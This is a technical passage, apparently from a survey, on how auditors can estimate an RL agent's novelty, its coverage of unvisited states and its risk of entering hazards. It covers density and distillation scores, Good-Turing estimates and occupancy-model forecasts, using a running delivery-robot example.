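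The paper proves a link with visit counts for a simplified version of the representation, but the bounds are loose. At γ = 0.9 they are 8.1 apart, while the term that contains the count varies by at most 0.9. Experiments give better evidence, though it is indirect, because better exploration doesn't prove that the counts are accurate. In RiverSwim, a small test problem with a large reward that is hard to reach, the bonus raised an agent's average return from about 25,000 to 1.2 million. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduced that gain and reached 3.0 million with a variant that takes rewards into account. A generative occupancy model provides no such count, because its probabilities add up to one throughout training.

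**Random network distillation.** *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks to score how novel a state is. The first has random weights, is never trained, and turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. The predictor's squared error is the novelty score, and it tends to be large for states unlike those the predictor was trained on.

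In a simplified version of the robot's case, the predictor is a table with one number per state, starting at zero, and each visit removes 10% of the remaining error. Suppose the random network gives 0.7 for the bay, −0.4 for the corridor and 0.9 for the stairs. After 990 visits, the bay's score is practically zero. After 10 visits, the corridor's is (0.4 × 0.9¹⁰)², or 0.019. The stairs, which the robot has not visited, score 0.9², or 0.81. If the random network had given 0.1 for the stairs, their score would be only 0.01, lower than the corridor's. Real versions use many outputs, which makes such a low score for an unvisited state less likely.

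| Score | A new state gets | Bay (990 visits) | Corridor (10) | Stairs (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus log density | a high score | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Pseudo-count, model that only counts | a low score | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Row sum of successor representation | a low score | 10.0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Distillation error | a high score | 0.00 | 0.019 | 0.81 |

Burda and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of the other digit fell as they included more examples of it. The method also works where outcomes are random, because the random network always gives the same output for the same state. A world model's prediction errors are a poor novelty score there, since they stay high even for a coin toss the agent has watched thousands of times.

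The scores are hard to interpret, though. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the prediction error is not a visit count, and that how fast it falls depends on how the network trains. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the random network needs suitable starting weights, and the signal disappears over time as the predictor generalises. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that seemingly small design and training choices can matter a good deal. An auditor would have to calibrate the score separately for each agent.

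### Unfamiliar images can have higher likelihood

All the scores in the table rank the three places correctly, but with camera images, density can get the order backwards. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The flow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood (here, the same as density) than it gave photographs of the kind it had trained on.

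Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. Two other types of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood. The auditor can't simply treat high likelihood as a sign that a state is new, because a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

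Geometry may partly explain why a density model can give unfamiliar states a high likelihood. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), where the density is lower by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, because there is so little volume near the centre. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that models tend to give simple images higher likelihood. A robot's density model might therefore rate a blank wall as more familiar than the building where the robot trained.

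The failure seems to be rare when the state is a short list of measurements. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared 14 methods on 47 tables of data, most with fewer than 100 columns. The likelihood from a normalising flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.86. The paper attributes this to the data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between them.

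Their result slightly overstates how well likelihood works, because they count a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better. In one dataset the flow scored below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because most of the alternatives did too. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average on the same datasets. Likelihood is still a reasonable first choice for a robot whose state consists of position, speed and battery charge, but it is a poor choice for raw camera images.

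### Density depends on the coordinates

Another objection applies even if the density model is perfect and the state has only one dimension. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for a change of coordinates. If a function f gives each state x a new description f(x), the density in the new description is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

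The denominator is the factor by which f stretches the volume around x. If one state has density 1.0 and another has density 0.1, the first seems ten times as familiar. Stretching the neighbourhood of the first state a hundredfold, while leaving the other alone, lowers the first density to 0.01. The second state then seems ten times as familiar, although the agent's history has not changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Such a change can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal state while the overall distribution stays the same.

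The choice of coordinates matters when the auditor uses an agent's own model, because the agent's encoder determines them. If the developers retrain the encoder, it may stretch some regions and compress others, and different states will then score as new. Pseudo-counts are less affected. For a state with a small probability, the pseudo-count is roughly 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), and stretching divides ρ and ρ′ by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If one extra visit raises the model's estimate from ρ to a ρ′ that is 10% higher, the count is about ten in any coordinates, as long as the model stays the same.

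### How well the replies work

A *typicality test* treats a state as new if its log-density is far above or below the average for the training record. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed the test for batches of inputs. Using a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. It is therefore less powerful for a single state, which is often all the auditor has. It also fails when familiar and new inputs have similar likelihoods, and the coordinate objection applies to it too.

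Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better density model does not solve the problem, because the best score depends on where the new states are. In their example, familiar states follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. Scoring states by the correct density for the familiar states gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because −2 and 2 are equally unlikely under it. A very inaccurate density centred far to the left gives 0.92, because states further to the right are less likely under it. But an auditor would know to prefer the inaccurate density only if they already knew that the new states lie to the right.

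*Likelihood ratios* make this assumption explicit. The auditor divides a state's density under the training record by its density under a *background distribution*, which represents what unfamiliar states might look like. This also removes the coordinate objection, because stretching scales both densities by the same factor. If the state with density 1.0 has a background density of 0.5, the ratio is 2. Stretching changes the densities to 0.01 and 0.005, and the ratio is still 2.

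Choosing the background model is difficult. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes a 2019 method by Ren and colleagues that trains the background model on corrupted copies of the training data. *Input complexity* corrects for how simple each image is, which also amounts to a likelihood ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs.

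Training examples that stand in for unfamiliar states help only if they resemble the unfamiliar states the agent later meets. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

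In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) run a flow-matching model backwards, from an image to the noise it would have come from. For a familiar image, the components of that noise should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The method tests whether they follow that curve and whether they are correlated. The table gives AUROC for this test and some of the alternatives. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The complexity correction uses the size of the compressed image file.

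| Familiar images | New images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

The noise test does best in every row, but 0.671 is too low for an auditor to rely on, and the test also raises false alarms for familiar images with large plain areas. An occupancy model built with flow matching could in principle use the same test, but a robot state with six variables would provide only six numbers to examine, instead of the 3,072 in each image. The test would also show whether a state is a plausible future from the present one, rather than whether the robot has been there.

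The remaining reply is to score states in a learned representation instead of raw pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a density model to the features from each of three image encoders. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the familiar data and tested the method on four other collections. Average AUROC was 0.638 with MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. Measuring the distance to the nearest familiar examples instead gave 0.666, 0.873 and 0.931, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between these two scoring methods.

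Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also compares each input with stored familiar examples. The less an input resembles them, the more the method distorts it before computing its likelihood. This ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, even when the flow receives meaningless noise in place of the original image. The ranking therefore seems to come mostly from the comparison with stored examples. An auditor with access to the training record could compare states with it directly.

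An agent's own encoder may be a poor choice for such comparisons, since it learns what the agent's task requires. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect that images of dogs were new. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that AUROC was only 0.537. A robot that never had to distinguish a dry floor from a wet one might likewise represent both in the same way. A strong general-purpose encoder would work better, although an agent's gradual drift into new states may be harder to detect than a switch from one image collection to another.

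### New states and dangerous states

An experiment by Burda and colleagues shows that novelty is different from danger. They plotted the distillation error over an episode of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game full of traps. The error rose sharply at the end, when the agent interacted with a torch that was new to it but harmless. Losing a life also raised the error, but by less, because the agent had already lost many. An overseer who paused the agent only when the error was highest would have paused it at the torch and not when it lost a life.

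A dangerous state can also become familiar. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a yard with forklifts twenty times a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision each time, and has no collisions in its first year. The record then contains 7,300 safe crossings, and the yard would count as familiar on any of the scores above. The chance of at least one collision in the following year is still about 52%.

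## Can it estimate how much has never been visited?

A novelty score rates a state that the auditor already has. Estimating how much the agent has never visited is harder because the record contains no examples of the missing states. The estimate must also be a share of some total, so the auditor must first choose a *reference set*, the states that the record ought to cover.

### The choice of reference set

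Suppose an auditor divides the delivery robot's building into 1,000 floor cells. Walls and sealed rooms take up 200 of them, and the robot entered 600 of the other 800 in training. Its operators expect it to spend 96% of its deployment time in those 600.

| Reference set | Covered by the record | Never visited |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state space | 600 of 1,000 cells | 40% |
| States reachable under some policy | 600 of 800 cells | 25% |
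| States expected in deployment | 96% of the robot's time | 4% |

If the operators then have the robot spend 30% of its time in a wing it had never entered, the last figure rises to about 33%, while the other two stay the same.

The whole state space is easy to define, but much of it may be irrelevant, and it grows quickly as each state is described in more detail. Adding ten levels of battery charge and eight headings turns the 1,000 cells into 80,000 combinations. Larger cells reduce the number, but a cell that includes both the edge of the bay and the top stair would count as visited even if the robot had never been on the stairs.

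The reachable set leaves out impossible states, but the auditor often can't work out which states belong to it. Software testers have the same problem. Analysing a program's code gives an upper limit on what tests could reach, but nobody can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, *Reachable Coverage*, 2023). Letting the robot act at random doesn't show which states are reachable either. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes, a random policy tries many actions, but only in the states it manages to reach.

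The states expected in deployment usually matter most for safety, but the auditor must forecast them. An occupancy model of the deployed policy could provide that forecast if its starting states and training data resemble deployment.

### Good-Turing estimation

If the agent will behave in deployment as it did while producing the record, the auditor can estimate the gap from the record alone. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and researchers also credit Alan Turing:

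estimated unseen probability = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 independent episodes under one policy and draws one state at random from each. If 40 grid cells each contain exactly one of the drawn states, a state drawn the same way from a new episode has about a 4% chance of being in a cell that contains none of the 1,000.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain why this works in *Just Wing It*. Each draw in turn is treated as the new one, and its cell is checked against those of the other 999. The cell is missing from them exactly when it turned up only once, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 draws.

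If the auditor picks the state by stopping each episode with probability 1−γ after every step, the result estimates the total occupancy mass of the cells not drawn, but does not show where those cells are. If a single cell chosen in advance, such as the top of the stairs, never appears in 1,000 independent draws, the auditor can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.3%, although many cells that rare can add up to 4%.

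### Consecutive states of one run

Using every state of one long run would give the auditor more data, but consecutive states are not independent, and this can make the Good-Turing estimate far too low. Pananjady and colleagues show this with a process that mostly stays where it is. For example, a robot might stay in its cell with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise jump to one of 100,000 cells at random. In 1,000 steps it visits about 100 cells, so the cells it has not visited hold 99.9% of the long-run probability. But it leaves only about ten of the visited cells after a single step, so the Good-Turing estimate of that probability is about 10/1,000, or 1%.

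To correct for this, the method takes each recorded state, leaves out all states fewer than τ steps before or after it, and checks whether its cell appears anywhere else in the run. With τ = 50, about 99% of the jumping robot's states count as new, which is close to the truth.

The window must be longer than the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's position hardly depends on where it started. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the average squared error is then at most the mixing time divided by the number of steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A run of 100,000 steps with a mixing time of 1,000 is therefore roughly as informative as 100 independent samples. The proof assumes a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities that has settled into its long-run behaviour, so it does not cover an agent whose policy is still changing.

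In *Next-token functional estimation*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) estimate the chance that the very next state is new. For the jumping robot this is only about 10%, because it usually stays where it is. Their method leaves out a window after each state but not before it. They prove that no estimator can guarantee, for all such chains, an error of smaller order than the mixing time divided by the number of steps. In a simulation with a mixing time of four steps, the Good-Turing error did not shrink in longer runs, while the windowed error did once the window was several times the mixing time.

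For continuous states, Nakul and colleagues estimate the chance that the next state lies farther than a chosen distance from every recorded one. Their method needs no grid cells, but its guarantee covers only states that consist of a single number.

Choosing the window requires a rough estimate of the mixing time, which is hard to get from one run. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, study a version of the mixing time that averages over starting states. They prove that, in the hardest cases, the run must grow in proportion to the ordinary mixing time and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes four times as many steps. A robot that spent a month in the east wing may seem to mix quickly because its record contains no sign of the west wing. An auditor with many separate episodes can avoid the problem by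 drawing one state from each.

### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers use the same statistics to decide when to stop. A *fuzzer* runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. Even if it finds none in a week, a *residual risk* remains, which is the chance that the next input exposes one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the paths that inputs take through a program to species in a rainforest survey. Since an undiscovered fault counts as an undiscovered species, the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the residual risk. In a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing across six security-critical programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

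The bound applies to agents only if the state description separates hazards from everything else. A collision in the forklift yard would happen in a familiar cell, so the estimate covers it only if the state description includes whether there is a collision.

A test input runs through many pieces of code, just as an episode passes through many states. Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* how this distorts the usual estimate. In their example, the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch and increases the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the runs that reached at least one element no other run reached. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

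An auditor could do the same with episodes. If 120 of 1,000 episodes contain a cell that no other episode entered, the next episode has about a 12% chance of entering at least one new cell. This uses every recorded state, and only the episodes have to be independent of each other.

On eight programs, the median error of the run-based estimate was a fifth of Good-Turing's. It was still a very loose bound on the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs, its average relative error ranged from about 40 to 350, compared with about 120 to 3,600 for Good-Turing. The bound is loose because most new code is not faulty, and most new cells in a building are presumably not dangerous either. Lee and Böhme also replace a count of zero with one, since an estimate of zero would wrongly imply that nothing is left to find.

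### When the policy changes

All these estimates assume that the next episode comes from the same process as the recorded ones. If the robot went left in all 1,000 episodes, every draw is in the bay and the estimate is zero or close to it. That is reasonable if the robot keeps going left. But if a software update makes it go right, its first step is certain to take it somewhere new, even though the estimate from the old episodes hasn't changed.

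Some fuzzers change in a similar way, because they favour inputs that have led to new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators greatly understate the risk for such fuzzers, since the chance of finding a particular fault rises over time. Corrections for this are still inaccurate. In Lee and Böhme's tests, the typical estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,600 with one existing correction and too high by a factor of about 33 with their own. For an agent that is still learning, the error could go in either direction, because its policy may become narrower or more exploratory.

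### Coverage measures in reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. Schweighofer and colleagues' *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the *state-action coverage* (SACo) of such a dataset by dividing its number of different state–action pairs by the number in a reference dataset. If the robot's record has 3,000 different pairs, it scores 0.25 against a reference with 12,000 and 1.5 against a reference with 2,000. Because SACo compares only the numbers of pairs, a record can score 1 and still leave out the part of the building where the stairs are.

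Researchers designed the measure to predict how well an agent will learn, and it does so with some success. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found that performance correlated strongly with coverage in problems with very many interacting agents. The quality of the recorded behaviour was a weaker predictor, except in datasets from experts or from random behaviour. But *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) points out that coverage and quality together do not show whether a dataset has enough examples near the states that a good policy uses. Nor do they show an auditor whether it has enough examples near the states that lead to a hazard.

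*State entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits across states. One version, the Rényi entropy of order 2, is −log Σ p(x)², where p(x) is the share of visits to state x. The sum is the chance that two visits drawn independently from p are to the same state, and its inverse can serve as an effective number of states. For the robot's occupancy after going right (0.10, 0.72 and 0.18), the sum is 0.56, so the effective number is about 1.8 out of a possible 3.

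Entropy can be computed without a reference set, but it gives no information about what the agent has not visited. A robot that spreads its time evenly over 100 cells has an effective number of 100, whether the building has 100 cells or 1,000.

Software engineers call a set of tests *adequate* if it exercises enough of a system to justify ending testing. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, offer something similar for agents. From sampled runs, they draw two boundaries around the states where a policy behaves safely, one tolerating fewer violations than the other, and call the states between them tentatively unsafe. A generative model of the states encountered so far proposes new starting points in that region, and the agent continues training from them. This reduced uncertainty about the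 policy's safety more effectively than random disturbances or extra random actions. An auditor could treat the size of the region as a sign of how much testing remains, provided the sampled runs are representative of deployment.

### Training an agent to cover more

Developers can also train an agent to fill gaps in its record. In June 2026, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, introduced ROVER, which trains an agent to spread out its occupancy measure before it has any task. The method minimises

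J = Σ k(x, y) d(x) d(y), summing over all pairs of states x and y

Here d is the occupancy measure from the agent's starting states, and k(x, y) is the similarity of states x and y. J is the average similarity of two states drawn independently from d. If k is 1 for identical states and 0 for all others, J is the sum of squares above, and minimising it maximises the entropy of order 2.

ROVER first learns features that determine which states count as similar. It then fits a linear map from the features of a state and action to the average features of the next state. It uses this map to calculate the average features of the occupancy by solving the recursion directly, without a generator or a density model. Finally, it adjusts the policy to reduce J.

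For a state and action unlike any in the record, the linear map predicts features close to zero, which would look like an easy way to reduce J. ROVER therefore sends the unsupported part of each prediction to an imaginary *sink* state that the agent never leaves. The sink's occupancy mass is the share of the predicted future that the data do not support.

An auditor could use that number. If the robot's record contained many trips into the corridor but no action taken there, going right would put 0.10 on the corridor and about 0.90 on the sink. But after the ten lucky trips to the bay, the sink mass would barely reflect the missing stairs. In a version with one table entry per state and action, an entry with n recorded examples sends λ/(n+λ) of its prediction to the sink, where λ is a setting of the regression. Going right then gives the sink 0.019 if λ is 0.1 and 0.0019 if λ is 0.01, while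 the true mass of the stairs is 0.18. The sink mass rises when an action has few examples, but it does not reflect an outcome missing from those examples.

Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER in small grid worlds of rooms and corridors, where it reached every state with fewer samples than the other methods. When the finished policy explored again from scratch, it needed about a tenth as many samples as in the first round. The training a policy needed to visit at least 95% of states within 20 episodes grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, from 2,800 steps for 43 states to 10,800 for 153.

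Several of the other methods also discovered many regions during training, but at any one time their policies often stayed in one region. An auditor who saw only their records would overestimate how widely the agents now move. Records that cover similar places can also differ in value. A standard offline algorithm learned to reach the farthest of five rooms only from ROVER's data, which had more examples of the route there. A different algorithm did better on distant goals with more evenly spread data.

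The experiments used only four actions and at most a few hundred states because the researchers wanted to study the objective in isolation. The sink's benefit depended on the amount of data. It stopped the policy from going back and forth between the first rooms when ROVER kept only the latest batch, but with large batches ROVER worked well even with no penalty on the sink.

### Using an occupancy model to locate a gap

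An occupancy model could show where a gap is, although this is a proposal and not a tested method:

1. Choose starting states and actions that are likely in deployment.
2. Draw a few thousand future states from the model.
3. Find the nearest state in the training record for each of them.
4. Group the samples that have no close match and look at where they lie.

The model needs to have learned from something other than the record used in step 3, because a perfectly trained model generates only states in the record it learned from. If it learned from the same record, unmatched samples would be either errors, like the samples that passed through walls, or guesses that fall between recorded states.

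Suppose instead that the model's data comes from a fleet of robots, some of which have fallen down the stairs. The model gives the stairs a probability of 0.18 after *right*, so about 540 of 3,000 samples match nothing in this robot's record, all of them on the stairs. With a single record, the auditor can still look for thinly covered regions by comparing each region's share of the predicted future with its share of the record.

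Sampling cannot find the stairs if none of the data include them, as with the ten lucky trips. All 3,000 samples match the record, and drawing more does not help.

The Good-Turing estimate may still give a hint. With one draw from each of the robot's thousand trips, about one draw would land in the corridor, so the estimate would be around 0.1%. This is close to the stairs' occupancy mass of 0.18% under the training policy, but it doesn't show where the unvisited states are. If the robot now always turns right, the stairs' mass rises a hundredfold to 18%. To learn about the stairs before a robot falls down them, the auditor needs information from outside the agent's experience, such as the building's floor plan.

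## Can it forecast entry into dangerous states?

Under the agent's present policy, the total occupancy mass of the hazard set depends on how long the agent stays there as well as how likely it is to enter, so it is easy to misread as a forecast of entry. When the robot goes right from A with γ = 0.9, the stairs have a mass of 0.18 if the robot stays there. If it leaves for the bay after one step, only that step counts, with a weight of 0.09, and the mass drops to 0.018, although the hitting probability is still 0.2.

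The error can be larger. If the hazard set contains both the corridor and the stairs, going right scores 0.28, although the robot is certain to enter the set at its first step. Whether a run ever touches the stairs is a statistic of the whole trajectory, and Farebrother and colleagues note that the random-stopping view of γ preserves expected rewards and occupancy but not statistics of this kind.

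### Making hazards permanent

The usual repair is to treat every hazard as a state the agent never leaves. If the robot enters the set at step T, all the weight from that step on falls on the set:

(1 − γ)(γᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = γᵀ⁻¹

The mass of the hazard set becomes the average of γᵀ⁻¹ over all runs, where T−1 is the number of steps before entry and runs that never enter contribute zero. This average is also the chance that the robot enters the set before the random stop. The stairs now get a mass of 0.18 however long the robot actually stays there, and the set that includes the corridor gets 1.

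The repair changes one training rule so that whenever the recorded next state is a hazard, that state is the target and the model's own prediction isn't used. But the overseer then has to choose the hazard set before training and can't add the corridor afterwards.

For a hazard that consists of one state, an ordinary occupancy model is enough to calculate the discounted chance of entry. The state's mass equals that chance times the mass the state would have if counting began there. The second factor is 1 if the robot stays on the stairs and 0.1 if it leaves after one step for good. In the latter case, dividing the mass of 0.018 by 0.1 gives 0.18 again. For a larger set, the factor depends on where the agent enters but lies between 1−γ and 1, so the discounted chance of entry lies between the set's mass and that mass divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 these limits differ by a factor of 100, a range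 too wide to be much use unless the auditor knows how long the agent tends to stay.

Neither method removes the discounting. At γ = 0.99, an entry that is certain to occur on the 501st step from now scores 0.0066, the same as a 0.66% chance of entry on the next step. The chance of ever entering is at least as large as the score, and the chance of entering within N steps is at most the score divided by γᴺ⁻¹. A score of 0.0066 therefore means at most a 1.8% chance of entry within 100 steps, but entry within 501 steps could still be certain.

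Raising γ to 0.999 would lift the score for the certain but distant entry to 0.61. However, the model would then need an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, five times the horizon at which Farebrother and colleagues measured their models' accuracy. A monitor that has a table of transition probabilities, like the one ProbGuard uses for language-model agents, can avoid discounting by computing the chance of entry step by step.

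### The spread between runs

An occupancy measure averages over all the runs that might follow. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *distributional successor measure*, which is the distribution of occupancies across individual runs. The occupancy of a single run is the discounted share of its time that it spends in each state.

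Suppose the robot has gone right. In 80% of runs the stairs' share is zero. In the other 20% it is 0.9 if the robot stays on the stairs and 0.09 if it leaves after one step. The average share is therefore 0.18 if it stays and 0.018 if it leaves, as before. But the chance that the share is above zero is 0.2 in both cases, which is the hitting probability.

The measure has its own recursion. Let M(x) be the occupancy of a random run from state x, δₓ a distribution with all its mass on x, and x′ the random next state. Then

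M(x) = (1 − γ) δₓ + γ M(x′)

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. The recursion for the ordinary occupancy measure averages over the possible next states at this point. Here each next state keeps its own future.

Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the measure with a *δ-model*, a collection of equally weighted generators that each represent one possible future. Training uses a distance between distributions to compare the states that two generators produce, and a second distance, built on the first, to compare the whole collection with its target. Training was more stable when the targets included several consecutive recorded steps, with about 80% of the target samples coming from the model's own predictions.

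One test used a gridworld in which wind pushes a randomly moving agent towards the corner of whichever quadrant it is in. The δ-model's generators predicted distinct futures, while the members of an ensemble of separately trained γ-models all predicted nearly the same blend of futures. For an auditor, agreement within an ensemble therefore only suggests that the models have learned the same average, not that the agent's future is predictable.

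In a second test, the researchers used the δ-model to predict the distribution of returns for reward functions it had not seen in training. Its predictions were closer to simulated returns than those from a step-by-step world model, the ensemble, or a prediction that put all the probability on the true average.

An auditor who knows the spread of outcomes can look at *tail risk*. A common measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which at level 0.4 is the average over the worst 40% of outcomes. After the robot goes right and stays wherever it ends up, half of the worst 40% of runs end on the stairs, so the average share on the stairs across that 40% is 0.45, compared with 0.18 across all runs. Wiltzer and colleagues compared two policies on two new reward functions. On one of these functions, one policy had the better mean and the other had the better CVaR. The δ-model ranked the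 policies correctly on both measures.

That is encouraging, but 40% is a large fraction to call a tail. With equally weighted generators, a future with a 1% chance can have its own generator only if there are at least a hundred of them. Discounting also remains a problem. At γ = 0.99, a fall after 500 steps gives the stairs a share of only 0.0066, which a learned model could easily treat as zero. The δ-model takes only the state as input, so someone would have to add the action as an input before an overseer could compare *left* with *right*. The method also requires that the state alone determines whether there is a danger. If the description of the forklift yard leaves out collisions, the δ-model can't recover how they are distributed across runs.

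### Predicting the number of steps

A more direct approach is to predict how soon the agent will meet danger. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary classification. After each training run, the method labels every state the agent visited with the number of actions it then took before meeting an unsafe state. If the run contained no unsafe state, its states get the largest label, the *safety horizon*. A network then learns to predict the distribution of labels from the state. For the corridor, a well-trained network would give a probability of 0.2 to "one step" and 0.8 to "not within the horizon".

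The labels come from complete runs, so the network never trains on its own predictions, and errors can't build up as they do with the recursion. For the same reason, the network can't combine a run that ended in the corridor with another that began there.

Mani and colleagues gave the forecast to the agent as an extra input. In one task, a simulated hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for learning under constraints, failed 6,667 times during training without the forecast and 4,797 times with it, while its return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In simulated driving, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47% with the forecast, though with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points over five training runs, and the total collision cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997.

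The forecast evidently contains useful information, though its probabilities may be wrong. An agent can learn from a risk score that is double the true risk in every state, but the same score would give an auditor with a fixed alarm threshold many false alarms.

The network also learns from many past policies, and the agents did worse when the researchers restricted it to data from the current policy. But the mixture is a drawback for an auditor who wants a forecast for the current policy. If the robot now always goes left, including its old right turns makes the forecast for A too high.

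Mani and colleagues also point out that an agent at the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state is in great danger, yet the network would rate its state as low risk because the end of the track is many steps away. The discounted score for an entry after 500 steps has the same weakness.

### Limiting the expected cost

A forecast can also restrict the agent's choices directly. In July 2026, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* introduced SafeDSR, which learns numerical features for each state and action. A second network predicts the discounted sum of these features over the agent's future. Multiplying this sum by a separate set of weights, which convert features into costs, gives the expected discounted cost of an action.

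The agent chooses the action that maximizes expected reward minus λ times expected cost. After each run, λ goes up if the cost exceeded a budget and down if it stayed below, in proportion to the difference.

In the experiments, an agent had to cross one, two or three rooms, and each step inside a marked cell counted 1 against a budget of 5. Such a budget limits the time spent in hazards but doesn't fix the chance of entering them. A policy that spends five steps in a marked cell on every run uses an average of 5. A policy that enters on one run in twenty and then stays for a hundred steps has the same average, but its chance of entry is 5% rather than 100%.

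The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds for 500,000 steps, at γ = 0.99. They measured how often the agent reached the goal without exceeding the budget on that run, which is a stricter test than staying within budget on average. With one room, SafeDSR settled at about 70%, while two existing methods exceeded 80%. SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms and 30% with three, where no other method consistently found safe routes. However, the researchers had tuned SafeDSR and left most of the other methods at their default settings.

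The tests that moved the hazards are more interesting for an auditor. After training the agent with a diamond-shaped hazard, the researchers replaced the diamond with a large square. In a harder test, they made the forbidden areas safe and the safe areas forbidden, except for small connections to the start and the goal. In both cases, the agent found acceptable routes after relearning only the weights for rewards and costs, although further training changed the results.

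Relearning the weights worked less well in areas the agent had avoided, because it had learned few useful features for them. Training the features first on random observations from the whole maze reduced the problem. Without this step, retraining the full model sometimes made performance worse. An agent that learns to avoid a hazard stops collecting data near it, so its model will be least reliable there when an auditor later needs a forecast for that area.

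### Three different warnings

All the methods so far forecast what happens under one policy or a mixture of past ones. An overseer may also want to know what the agent could do after an update, or if someone gave it a different goal. That requires a comparison of policies, and three warnings then need to be kept apart:

- *The agent will probably enter.* The chance of entry is high under the present policy.
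- *The agent can enter.* The chance of entry is above some limit under at least one policy.
- *The agent can no longer avoid entering.* The chance of entry is close to 1 under every policy.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps as the total probability, under a given policy, of all paths that reach one in that time. The maximum over policies shows whether the agent can enter an unsafe state, and the minimum shows whether it can still stay out. The proof uses a method related to the repair above, but without discounting. It transforms the system so that its final state shows whether a run was ever unsafe.

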